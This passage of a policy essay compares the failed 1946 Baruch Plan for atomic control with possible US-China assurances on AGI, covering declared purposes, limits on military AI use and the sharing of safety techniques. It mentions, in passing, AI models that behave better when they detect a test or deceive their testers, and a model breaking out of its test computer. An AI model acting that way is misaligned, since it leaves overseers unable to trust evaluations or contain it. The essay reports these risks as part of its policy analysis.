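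The consultants considered leaving dangerous plants in national hands and sending inspectors, but decided that this could not work. The early steps toward a power station and toward a bomb are the same, so an inspector at a national uranium mine would have to judge what the government intended to do with the ore. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, the inspector would only need to check whether anyone else was mining it. Opening an unauthorized mine would be a "red light", even without proof that the ore was going into bombs. The same applied to an unauthorized reactor that produced plutonium.

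They also argued that as long as countries competed in this field, each would be tempted to cheat on a ban and would suspect the others of cheating. An agency that only policed other people's work would soon fall behind the science and miss new ways to evade the rules, and good scientists would not want to work for it. The Authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that no country would have a large head start if the system collapsed. A government that seized the plants on its territory would give the others a clear warning.

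This plan required a clear distinction between safe and dangerous activities, and the consultants based part of that distinction on a technique that did not exist yet. Oppenheimer hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by adding another isotope that would make it useless for bombs but still usable in power stations. Other scientists attacked the idea within weeks, and it never worked as he had hoped.

The order in which countries would act caused the most trouble. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, describes how the consultants said almost nothing about it until Acheson's committee made them add a section. Bush pointed out that the United States was sending its soldiers home and relying on the bomb while the Soviet Union kept its large armies, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviets stronger. General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, wanted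 the stages spelled out so that Americans could see where they would stand if "someone suddenly doublecrossed them". The consultants thought it bad tactics to write distrust of other countries into the plan, but they expected someone else to write the section if they refused.

In its final form, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* has the Authority begin by gaining control of raw materials and leaves most of the remaining sequence to negotiation. It also says that the United States would be in a favorable position if the effort collapsed at any point. This assurance was meant to calm Americans, but the State Department published the report in March 1946, so Soviet officials could also read it and infer that a collapse would leave them at a disadvantage.

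### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. His speech of June 14, 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the international authority but left more of the mining and refining to private business. It also made two changes that mattered more to Moscow.

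Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto action against itself. Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto its own punishment for breaking the atomic rules. He argued that there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann replied that the veto didn't matter, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and they could do that with or without a vote. Baruch therefore spent much of his bargaining effort on a clause that added little to American security. The veto was the Soviet Union's main protection in an organization where the United States and its allies had most of the votes.

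The other change fixed the order of the steps, which the consultants had left open. A survey of the world's uranium and thorium would come early. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and share its know-how only when the whole system of control was working and punishments were in place. Before a country gives up a winning weapon, Baruch told the delegates, "it must have more than words to reassure it". Stalin could have demanded the same reassurance before giving up a weapon he had not yet built.

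Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, saw the problem from the Soviet side. In a July letter to Truman, he compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviets had only two cards, which were American ignorance of how far Soviet research had got and of how much uranium and thorium the country had. The United States was asking to see both before it decided whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have walked away after the early stages having given up very little.

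Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first sign a ban on making and using atomic weapons, and would destroy existing ones within three months. A committee would work on ways of checking compliance. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. On this schedule, the United States might have had to disarm before anyone had agreed on how to inspect the Soviet Union.

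| Proposal | First step | American bombs | Checking | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimson, September 1945 | Direct deal among the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | Impounded under the deal; production stops if the others agree to stop too | Not specified | Not specified |
| Acheson and Lilienthal, March 1946 | International control of uranium and thorium | Given up at a stage to be negotiated | Authority owns the dangerous steps and looks for secret ones | Early warning, so that other countries can act |
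| Baruch, June 1946 | Survey of uranium and thorium | Given up once controls work | Authority owns or manages the dangerous steps and inspects the rest | Swift punishment, with no veto |
| Gromyko, June 1946 | Ban on atomic weapons | Destroyed within three months | Methods to be worked out by a committee | National laws; veto stays |

Neither government moved far. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, a scientific adviser warned Moscow in October that its delegation seemed to oppose verification altogether. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov then suggested permanent international inspection within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved. This was a concession on paper, but it left the veto in place. In later talks, Wu recounts, the Soviets would accept only periodic inspections of declared plants. Secret plants were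 the main concern, and most of the Commission complained that the Soviets had almost nothing to offer on them.

At the end of December 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission voted 10–0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based largely on the American proposals. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. Talks dragged on until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

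### What undercut the offer

The United States kept making bombs throughout the talks. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked in its first detailed attack on the plan why the Americans should be allowed to do so for most of the transition. American officials reasoned that their shrinking army needed the bomb to deter a Soviet attack on Europe. Even so, pausing production during the negotiations would have been a good costly signal, and Stimson had proposed something close to it. The United States would have given up little, because its whole stockpile at the end of 1946 was about seven bombs. But that number was so secret that Moscow could not have judged the size of the sacrifice.

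On July 1, 1946, seventeen days after Baruch's speech, the American military exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll. It exploded another under water on July 25. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the tests to rivalry between the armed services, each of which wanted a larger role in atomic war. If so, the tests were not meant as a message to Stalin. But foreign governments find explosions easier to believe than speeches, and they have to interpret everything a state does, including what its navy and air force do for their own reasons.

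Soviet conduct also damaged the talks. Stalin had ordered a crash program to build the bomb in August 1945, months before the Commission existed. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, passed secrets from the project to the Soviets. News of a Soviet spy ring broke in February 1946, and American support for international control fell sharply. Espionage also made the American offer less valuable, because Washington was proposing to share its knowledge in stages, as a reward for cooperation, and Soviet spies were already supplying some of it. Some of the knowledge was already public. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a Russian translation of the Smyth Report, the official American account of how the project had worked.

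### Sincere, cynical or both

Historians disagree about whether the American proposal was sincere. The case for sincerity is strongest for the consultants. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the consultants believed their plan could work. The United States would have lost its monopoly if every stage had gone ahead, so it would have been odd to propose the plan purely for show. Truman was interested enough to let the proposal go to the United Nations, and Baruch offered it as a basis for discussion.

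The historian Shane Maddock, however, has described Baruch's version as an obvious propaganda ploy. Some American officials expected negotiations to satisfy a worried public, and expected the Soviet Union to take the blame if the talks failed. Baruch's team thought their plan was the most the United States could safely offer. They preferred no deal to a compromise because they believed that, without a deal, America would stay ahead in atomic weapons for decades. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda.

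I̶t seems most likely that both accounts are right about different people.

Oppenheimer wanted the plan to succeed. Baruch was willing to make a deal, but only on his own terms. Other officials cared mainly about who would get the blame. Motives are probably this mixed in any large government, which makes it hard for a rival, even one with good spies, to tell whether an offer is sincere.

The Soviet reply is open to the same suspicion. Historians believe Moscow did not expect Washington to accept Gromyko's proposal, and that it wanted good publicity and perhaps some information about the American program. The Wilson Center account shows Stalin and Molotov editing their positions carefully, but that does not mean they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

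A better offer might not have won Stalin over. Gromyko was certain forty years later that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and Zaidi and Dafoe agree that any one of several causes would have been enough to make the plan fail. The hardest of these to remove is the trade-off between transparency and security. The United States needed enough access to be sure that the Soviets had no secret program, but the same access would have revealed targets for American bombers. Soviet leaders had reason to fear this. While only the United States had the bomb, several American generals favored using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting it, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war.

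Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine success only if history had gone very differently, for example if Stalin had died in the fall of 1945 or the two countries had been equally strong. Some doubt remains, partly because historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. Gromyko said that Stalin understood Truman would never give up the bomb, so Stalin's refusal may have depended partly on what he expected of the Americans. Truman also never tried Stimson's direct approach. But Stalin had started his crash program some weeks before Stimson wrote the memorandum, so the chance of success was probably small.

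### How support formed and secrecy weakened it

The plan got surprisingly far. Zaidi and Dafoe find that a government can adopt a radical proposal as official policy when a technology is frightening enough and people have lost faith in ordinary politics. In 1946 the public had just seen a world war and the destruction of two cities by atomic bombs, and famous atomic scientists were campaigning hard for international control.

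But the coalition behind international control was weak. It included a few influential officials who put national power first and quickly dropped the policy once the Soviets looked more threatening. Their motives were sometimes petty. Secretary of State James Byrnes, for example, set up the Acheson committee partly to keep atomic diplomacy inside his own department. Public support was also weak. In September 1945, about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, though 90% thought other countries would soon have it anyway. Many scientists spent 1946 fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy at home, which left them less time for the international plan.

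Secrecy made this worse because it let one man shape what others believed. From late 1945 Groves usually said that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb, though they took only four. His confidence rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, so most of his listeners could not check his reasoning. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard disagreed with him, but security rules kept them from arguing the point openly. Truman believed Groves, so he had little reason to trade away a monopoly he expected to last.

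The secrecy also confused military planners, who in January 1946 wrote a war plan that required 196 bombs when the country had only a handful. Here it mostly hid the facts from Americans who needed them, though Zaidi and Dafoe note that secrecy can help diplomacy by letting leaders make friendly gestures that a hawkish public would punish.

### The five questions applied

The five questions for any assurance show why Moscow had little reason to believe the American promise to give up the bomb.

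A hostile American government could have made the same offer as a sincere one, learned where the Soviet uranium was, and then found an excuse to stop before the final stage. The plan would therefore have given the Soviets little evidence of American sincerity during most of its stages. Stimson's version would have given them better evidence, because the United States would have stopped production at the outset.

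Moscow would have noticed an American refusal to hand over the enormous plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, but it could not have seen a few hidden bombs. Timing was a bigger problem, since the Soviets would have discovered American bad faith only after they had revealed their mines and laboratories. The United States would have been much better placed to detect Soviet cheating in time. With the Authority as the only lawful operator, any Soviet mine or reactor would have been a plain violation, and Washington might have had months of warning before a Soviet bomb was ready.

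The Americans would also have risked little by committing a breach. Baruch's penalties formally applied to every country, but nobody could punish the only atomic power. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected that any international authority would in practice be an American one.

The promise might not have survived American politics either. Baruch had assured the Senate that there would be no agreement without the consent of Congress. Even Britain, the closest ally of the United States, did not get the atomic help it had been promised. Roosevelt had agreed in 1944 to full collaboration after the war. In April 1946, less than two years later, Truman told the British that this covered only basic science, as Wu relates, and a new law soon prohibited the kind of help they had expected.

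### How far the comparison with AI holds

The problem of sequence would be much the same for AGI. Washington would repeat Baruch's mistake if it asked Beijing to open its data centers before the United States accepted any limits, and Beijing would repeat Gromyko's if it demanded that American laboratories stop work before anyone discussed inspection. Dividing the exchange into small matching steps might help, but a country could keep a copy of any model it handed over, which it couldn't do with a bomb.

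A leading state that asks others to stop first is also in the position the United States was in when it proposed the Baruch Plan. Salib predicts that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, which resembles Molotov's objection at the United Nations in 1946 that the plan was a device for preserving the American nuclear monopoly. And if a national AGI program were secret, a few officials could control what the president believed about China's progress, as Groves did with Soviet progress on the bomb.

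The campaign group ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* (2024) concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit. It recommends building trust through modest verification first, as the superpowers did in the arms talks of the 1970s. That advice is sensible, but ControlAI also calls the surrender of such power "largely symbolic" in arms control. In 1946 the surrender would have been substantial, because the Americans would have given up their main counterweight to the Soviet army and Stalin would have forgone the bomb.

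The cleverest parts of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan are the hardest to apply to AI. Governments controlled atomic technology from the start, and in 1946 it had hardly any commercial uses. Private companies lead in AI and already sell it around the world, so an authority that owned every dangerous step would have to take over much of a large industry. AI also doesn't depend on a scarce ore like uranium. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent, but they have many harmless uses, so a new data center is not the clear warning that an unauthorized uranium mine would have been.

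Zaidi and Dafoe list further differences. Everyone had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city, while the dangers of AI are harder to picture. Additional nuclear weapons add little once a country has enough to retaliate after any attack. AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful, so both sides have more reason to keep developing it.

The United States also had a monopoly on atomic weapons in 1946, while China already has capable AI laboratories. This could make a bargain easier, because each country would have work it could stop and show to the other. Zaidi and Dafoe think rough equality is one of the conditions under which atomic control might have succeeded. But a narrow lead also makes the leader more nervous about pausing. Truman could believe he had years to spare, while an American president who thought the lead was a few months would worry that even a short pause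 might lose it.

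## Declared purposes and limits on military use

A president who will not risk even a short pause in development can still make promises about the finished system. A declared purpose states what an AGI program is for, such as curing disease or defending the country. A limit on use commits the government not to do certain things with the result, such as letting a machine order an attack. Purposes are easier to announce, partly because they are hard to violate, since a government can describe nearly anything it does as "defense". A good limit names an act that both sides would recognize as a violation.

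### Planning for success

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how to make a US government project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the government should start one. She argues that project leaders need a plan not only for reaching AGI first but also for the "end-state", the world after the project succeeds, and that they should start planning for it no later than the technical work begins. Their plan for using a decisive advantage, she writes, should involve no violence, leave adversaries their sovereignty and avoid provoking retaliation.

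Hastings-Woodhouse calls this a "very fine needle to thread" and says it may be impossible. Even if the United States reached AGI first and used its lead only to stop China from building a rival system, without killing anyone or removing the Chinese government, Beijing would have lost control of its own technology policy under threat of force and might well retaliate. If the United States left China alone, the lead might not last. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to keep authoritarian states from dominating the world through AI, which is hard to do while leaving them free to build any AI they like. If no plan meets her conditions, she would put diplomacy ahead of the decisive advantage. She would also keep the option of abandoning the race if nobody could build AGI safely.

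The proposed project would have a Geopolitics Division to prepare for military threats, theft of model weights and an adversary's AGI. Governments normally keep such plans secret, but secret plans don't reassure rival states. If the United States published only the peaceful parts, China would still wonder what the classified parts contained.

### What "peaceful purposes" meant for NASA

In July 1958, less than ten months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, Congress passed the act that founded NASA. The act declared that American activities in space "should be devoted to peaceful purposes for the benefit of all mankind". It put civilians in charge of these activities, but the Defense Department kept all those that mainly concerned weapons, military operations or national defense. NASA also had to pass on discoveries of military value.

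The CIA and the Air Force were already developing a spy satellite, Corona, behind a cover story about scientific research. It returned its first photographs of Soviet territory in August 1960. American officials saw no contradiction, because they took "peaceful" to mean "non-aggressive" rather than "non-military".

NASA largely lived up to the clause. It published its science and launched astronauts on live television, and this openness probably did more for its reputation than the wording of the law. The Soviets remained suspicious anyway. In the 1970s their analysts could not find an economic justification for the Space Shuttle, a NASA project, and one study considered whether it could dive over Moscow and drop a nuclear bomb. The bombing theory was wrong, but the Air Force had helped shape the Shuttle's design and later flew secret payloads on it.

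Keeping civilian and military work apart would be even harder in an AGI program, because copying a civilian model's weights to a military network might take only minutes.

Civilian control would not prove that military use was limited either. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a civilian-led board of technical experts and cites the Interim Committee of 1945, which advised the president on atomic energy. As she notes, its first duty was to advise on using the bomb against Japan. From 1947 a civilian commission also ran the plants that made American nuclear weapons. The proposed AGI board would rule on technical safety and leave strategic uses to other officials, so a rival could infer little about those uses from the board's membership.

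### Competing with the language of dominance

Rival states would weigh a declared peaceful purpose against what American officials say elsewhere. An executive order that Trump signed in January 2025 makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The White House website that hosts *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet on Chinese leader Xi Jinping's state visit that September, lists "Lead the World in AI" first among the top priorities in its menu. Most people who talk this way probably mean market share, and the order mentions human flourishing and economic competitiveness alongside national security. Still, a Chinese analyst can't be sure that the president means only market share.

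Chinese officials have the opposite habit, and it doesn't win them much trust. In *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026), a press conference transcript from China's Ministry of National Defense, the ministry's spokesperson said that China's defense policy is defensive and that China never engages in an arms race with anyone. The statement probably led few people in the Pentagon to change their plans.

Talk of dominance is popular with many voters, so an American president who gave it up would lose a little support. Beijing could therefore learn slightly more from a president who stopped using the word than from one who kept it and added "for the benefit of all."

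### Publishing the model's rules

A national program could go further and publish the rules it trains its model to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish such documents for their commercial models. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's document directs its Claude models to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. A government could include a rule that its model must not help overthrow a foreign state.

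A rival can test a rule that the model must refuse to help plan a coup more easily than it can test a promise made in a speech. A Chinese laboratory with access to the model could send it 1,000 disguised requests for help in planning a coup and count the refusals. If the model helped with 300 of them, either the government was insincere about the rule or the training had failed.

A perfect score would prove much less, because the rival would have to know that the model it tested was the one American agencies used. Anthropic's document covers only its general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some of its specialized models don't fully fit it. A government could train the rule out of a private copy and run it on a closed network. Some models may also behave better when they detect a test. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that models that seem safe in evaluations may be deceiving their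 testers.

The word "illegitimate" would also cause disputes. The Chinese Communist Party would want to know whether it covers helping a pro-democracy uprising, and an honest American answer might not reassure it. Published rules make the purpose of the public model easier to check, but a rival mainly fears the model it cannot see. Some researchers hope to address this with AI systems that obey treaties whatever their owners order, but this would work only if the owners could not replace those systems.

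### Four limits on use

The limits that matter most to a rival differ in which fears they address and in how they fail:

| Limit | What it would rule out | Fear it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of force | AI launching attacks on its own | War by accident | A person can approve an attack without really deciding on it |
| No first use | Opening a conflict with AI-made weapons, such as a cyberweapon that shuts down a power grid | Surprise attack | Preparations for retaliation look like preparations for attack |
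| No attack on the nuclear deterrent | Using AI to find missile submarines or disable the command system | Defeat and coercion | Ordinary surveillance and missile defense do some of the same work |
| No interference in government | Using AI for covert propaganda or to organize a coup | Regime change | Governments disagree about what counts as interference |

A no-first-use pledge is simplest for nuclear weapons, because everyone would notice a nuclear explosion. China has pledged since 1964 never to use them first. The use of AI is harder to notice, so a pledge would have to name particular weapons or effects. Cyberweapons are a difficult case because an attacker has to break into a network long before doing any damage there, and a state that wanted only to retaliate might break in too. In 2024 President Biden complained to Xi about Chinese cyberattacks on American civilian infrastructure,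 according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Chinese hackers could have alarmed Washington just as much without violating a no-first-use pledge.

A promise to leave the rival's nuclear deterrent alone would address its gravest fear but conflict with American doctrine. Guidance from 2013 requires the armed forces to maintain "significant counterforce capabilities", the ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, and later administrations have not renounced them. Washington would also have to decide whether the promise covered missile defense, which Trump announced a large expansion of in January 2025, the "Golden Dome". Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) counts this expansion among the signs that nuclear powers are investing in deterrence instead of cooperation.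 India and Pakistan have a narrower agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of these every January since 1992. It covers reactors and fuel plants, so it offers little protection to missiles.

In January 1981, to free the American hostages in Tehran, the United States pledged not to intervene "directly or indirectly, politically or militarily, in Iran's internal affairs". By 2026, as Perry World House notes, the United States and Israel had tried to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and to coerce Tehran into negotiating away its nuclear program. An American lawyer could argue that a nuclear program is not an internal affair, and Chinese officials would expect a similar argument about Taiwan.

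Human control of force is the only one of the four on which Washington and Beijing have announced any common ground. Both governments can accept it without giving up any weapons, which makes agreement easier. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and Perry World House doubts that such treaties will return in a world with three major nuclear powers. It sees more potential in agreements that address AI and nuclear weapons together than in other agreements on either subject.

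### Human control, from Lima to Shenzhen

When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House readout. China's summary included the same point. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement (The White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

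Affirming a need is weaker than promising to act on it. The sentence also covers only the final decision. An AI system could still interpret the radar data, estimate how many minutes remain and recommend a response, leaving a frightened leader only to approve it. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which went on duty in 1985, shows how much can be automated while humans keep control. Once the leadership had activated it in a crisis, a few officers in a bunker could have launched the surviving missiles if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with Moscow failed.

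The Lima statement is useful for preventing accidents. Each leader now knows that the other recognizes the danger of letting a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and a general who proposed doing so would have to explain why the president should contradict a public statement. The statement gave Beijing little information about American intentions, because a government planning a conquest would also want to keep control of its nuclear weapons.

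Two years later, Trump and Xi apparently agreed on something much broader when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the result on CNBC the next day, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the term the two leaders had agreed in September to use for AI, according to the White House account in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

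Treasury Secretary Bessent narrowed the scope of the agreement as the interview went on. He said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and later described it as an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These rules would be very different, and the narrowest is the easiest to keep but the least useful. A rule about "any military decisions" would cover the firing of a ship's gun that has a few seconds to shoot down an incoming missile. A rule about "major military actions" would leave AI free to carry out small strikes on its own. If a human only has to help launch an operation, AI could choose every target after that.

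In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The article presents this as Xi's view of what both should do and does not mention military decisions or an agreement about them. The phrase "under human control" had already appeared in the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), about Xi's visit to the White House two months earlier. That article also described Trump as resisting curbs.

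On November 26 a reporter asked China's Ministry of National Defense whether, after Shenzhen, it would welcome a visit by the American defense secretary. The spokesperson promised to carry out the leaders' "important consensus" but did not mention AI. This does not contradict Bessent, but the most detailed description of a military understanding comes from a finance minister's television interview, so China could easily give a different account of it later.

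Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The most important word to define is "involved". An officer who has to approve 400 targets in an eight-hour shift, without a break, has 72 seconds for each. That officer is involved even though the AI has done most of the deciding.

The two governments also start from different definitions. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and leaves commanders to work out what is appropriate. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations, China defined a weapon as a lethal autonomous weapon only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started. Almost no army would want a weapon like that, so banning it would change very little.

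Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", but he also insisted that American laboratories keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Two countries can race to build better AI and still keep people in charge of their weapons, but if AI can plan and fight faster than people can approve its plans, the side that waits for approval may lose battles. As AI improves, keeping human control will become a greater military disadvantage. Keeping it would then be better evidence of restraint, but both armies would be more tempted to drop it. Trump and Xi could at least agree on a written text when they meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

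### Two Soviet promises

In June 1982, Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko read the United Nations a message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, pledging that the Soviet Union would never use nuclear weapons first. NATO governments were unimpressed. They relied on threatening to use nuclear weapons first because they feared losing a conventional war in Europe, so the Soviet Union was giving up an option it needed less than they did.

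After German reunification in 1990, West German officials went through the East German army's files. They found plans and exercises in which Warsaw Pact forces used nuclear weapons early and in large numbers. Some dated from after 1982, when the Soviet Union pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, so the pledge at first appeared to be a lie.

In many of the scenarios, however, NATO had already used nuclear weapons or seemed about to, and an officer who fires because the enemy is preparing to fire may not think of this as going first. Former Soviet officers also told American interviewers in the 1990s that by the 1980s the General Staff hoped to keep a war conventional. NATO could not have learned any of this from the pledge itself. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993, when its conventional forces were in decline and nuclear first use looked more useful.

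The Soviet germ-weapons program was a much clearer breach. The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action, as Baruch had feared in the atomic case.

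The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons program, hiding much of it in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization for making medicines and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found this plausible. Western governments got convincing evidence only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

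President Nixon renounced germ weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, and the United States destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union kept building the weapons anyway. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy chief and later moved to the United States, recalled that Soviet specialists did not believe the renunciation and assumed that the Americans had only hidden their work better.

AI shares the features of germ weapons that helped the Soviet Union cheat on the ban against them. Harmless and forbidden work use the same equipment, a small team can do a lot of damage, and a civilian organization makes good cover. A data center would hide forbidden work even better than a vaccine factory, because there would be no anthrax leak to expose it.

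### What an unverified limit can still do

Despite the two Soviet cases, unverified limits can be useful. Through budgets and careers, they can restrain the state that makes them, even when they fail to reassure anyone else. The American germ-weapons program did end after 1969. Part of its main site, Fort Detrick in Maryland, became a cancer research center, scientists found other jobs, and officers stopped training with the weapons. A later president who wanted the program back would have needed money, buildings and years of work.

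A pledge can also change what armies practice. In July 1982 the Soviet defense minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote that because of the new pledge, military training would focus more on keeping a war from turning nuclear, and controls against unauthorized launch would become stricter. Soviet exercises had begun to emphasize conventional war years earlier, so the pledge may have followed the policy instead of causing it. Even if so, it gave officers who preferred the policy an argument against those who did not.

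China's pledge fits its conduct better. For decades it kept a small arsenal and stored most warheads apart from the missiles, which is poorly suited to a surprise attack. American analysts could observe some of this directly. They have become more suspicious as China has built more missiles, although the wording of the pledge has not changed. Perry World House writes that a Chinese missile test in the Pacific in July 2026 highlighted uncertainty about China's motives.

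The Shenzhen understanding could work in a similar way if the Pentagon wrote it into contracts. Manufacturers would build weapons that wait for an operator's confirmation, and operators would train on them. Anyone who wanted to remove the confirmation step would have to redesign and retest the software and persuade the lawyers. Insiders who saw a breach could point to a clear rule. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes protected channels for technical staff to report safety risks, and a government could open them to reports of forbidden military work.

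The loss of expertise makes an abandoned weapons program hard to restart, but AGI would weaken this restraint. American specialists took years to build up their knowledge of germ weapons, and much of it was lost when they left. If copies of an AI system can do the same work, a government could assemble a new team within hours. It would still need some physical equipment, and that equipment is the most promising target for a limit.

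### Which limits a rival could believe

The five questions for any assurance give different answers for a declared purpose and for each of the four limits. The table combines two of them, whether a rival could see a breach and whether it would see it in time:

| Assurance | Would a hostile government say the same? | Could a rival see a breach in time? | What would a breach cost? | Would it survive a new government? |
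|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful purpose | Yes | No; the words are too broad | Some embarrassment | The words might; their meaning could change |
| Human control of force | Yes; it wants control too | Not from outside the system | Little, unless an accident followed | Only if weapons and training depended on it |
| No first use | Yes, especially before a surprise attack | No; the attack is the breach | Retaliation, if the victim still could | Russia dropped the Soviet pledge |
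| No attack on the nuclear deterrent | Less readily, if it had to give up equipment | Partly; large equipment takes years to build | A lot before the program succeeds, much less afterward | For as long as the equipment would take to build |
| No interference in government | Yes | Slowly, and both sides would argue about it | Little | The Iranian precedent is poor |

A limit on attacking a rival's nuclear deterrent is the best of these limits because the most dangerous uses of AI need more than a capable model. Even a superintelligence cannot find a submarine without data from satellites, ships or underwater sensors. The United States could cancel a planned sensor network near China's submarine bases and let China monitor the site. A hostile government would be reluctant to do either, and a later president who changed course would need time to build the network. Existing sensors would still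 worry Beijing, and a good enough model might extract more from their data than anyone expects, so the cancellation would give China time and some evidence about American intentions. The US Navy would lose a way of tracking Chinese submarines in wartime and would certainly object.

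## Sharing safety techniques with a rival

Some advocates want a national AGI program to share what it knows about safety, even with the country it is racing, because an accident in an American laboratory could harm people in China. An assurance such as canceling a sensor network near China's submarine bases would not protect them from such an accident.

### What a program could share

A program has at least five kinds of safety knowledge to offer:

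1. Tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can help someone make a germ weapon or break into a power company's network.
2. Training methods that make a model more likely to follow instructions and less likely to deceive people.
3. Security practices that stop thieves from copying model weights.
4. Reports of incidents, such as a model breaking out of the computer on which its developers were testing it.
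5. Evidence of a danger serious enough that the program paused its work.

One purpose of sharing safety techniques is to make an accident abroad less likely. The United States would gain from this even if China remained hostile, because a careless Chinese laboratory could endanger Americans. The other purpose is to show China that American developers take the risk of an accident seriously, which would give China less reason to sabotage their program out of fear.

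An act can serve one of these purposes but not the other. If American scientists quietly gave a Chinese laboratory a better way to detect deception by AI models, an accident would become less likely, but Chinese leaders might never hear about it. If the president published a frank account of a failed American test, Chinese leaders would learn that Washington worries about its own models, but the account might not help make Chinese models safer.

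Some of this knowledge would work against the country that shared it. Better security at Chinese laboratories would keep out criminals and terrorists, but it would also keep out American spies and make covert sabotage harder. American intelligence agencies might well object.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

The United States has given safety technology to a rival before. In the early 1960s it shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without the right code. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962, and that December the Pentagon's top lawyer, John McNaughton, described them at an arms control conference in Michigan. Americans would be safer if the Soviets copied the idea, because a rebellious Soviet officer with a working bomb could start a war.

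*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this was possible. Both countries saw the benefit of preventing accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. The United States could keep its codes and warhead details secret.

Later locks were more complicated and more closely tied to the workings of the bomb, so it became harder to explain a lock without also explaining the bomb. The Clinton administration declined to share the technology with China in the early 1990s, and the Bush administration later withheld it from Pakistan. Both feared revealing too much about American weapons.

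The episode suggests sharing AI safety ideas early, while they are still simple. But a method that makes an AI system safer often makes it more useful too, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful.

### Which areas are safest

Bucknall and Siddiqui's 20 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. They identify four risks in working with a rival on AI safety:

- The research could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones.
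- It could help the rival more than the country that shares, and so shrink that country's lead.
- It could expose other secrets. To estimate how much damage an AI cyberattack would do to a power grid, researchers need to know the grid's weak points.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both countries use.

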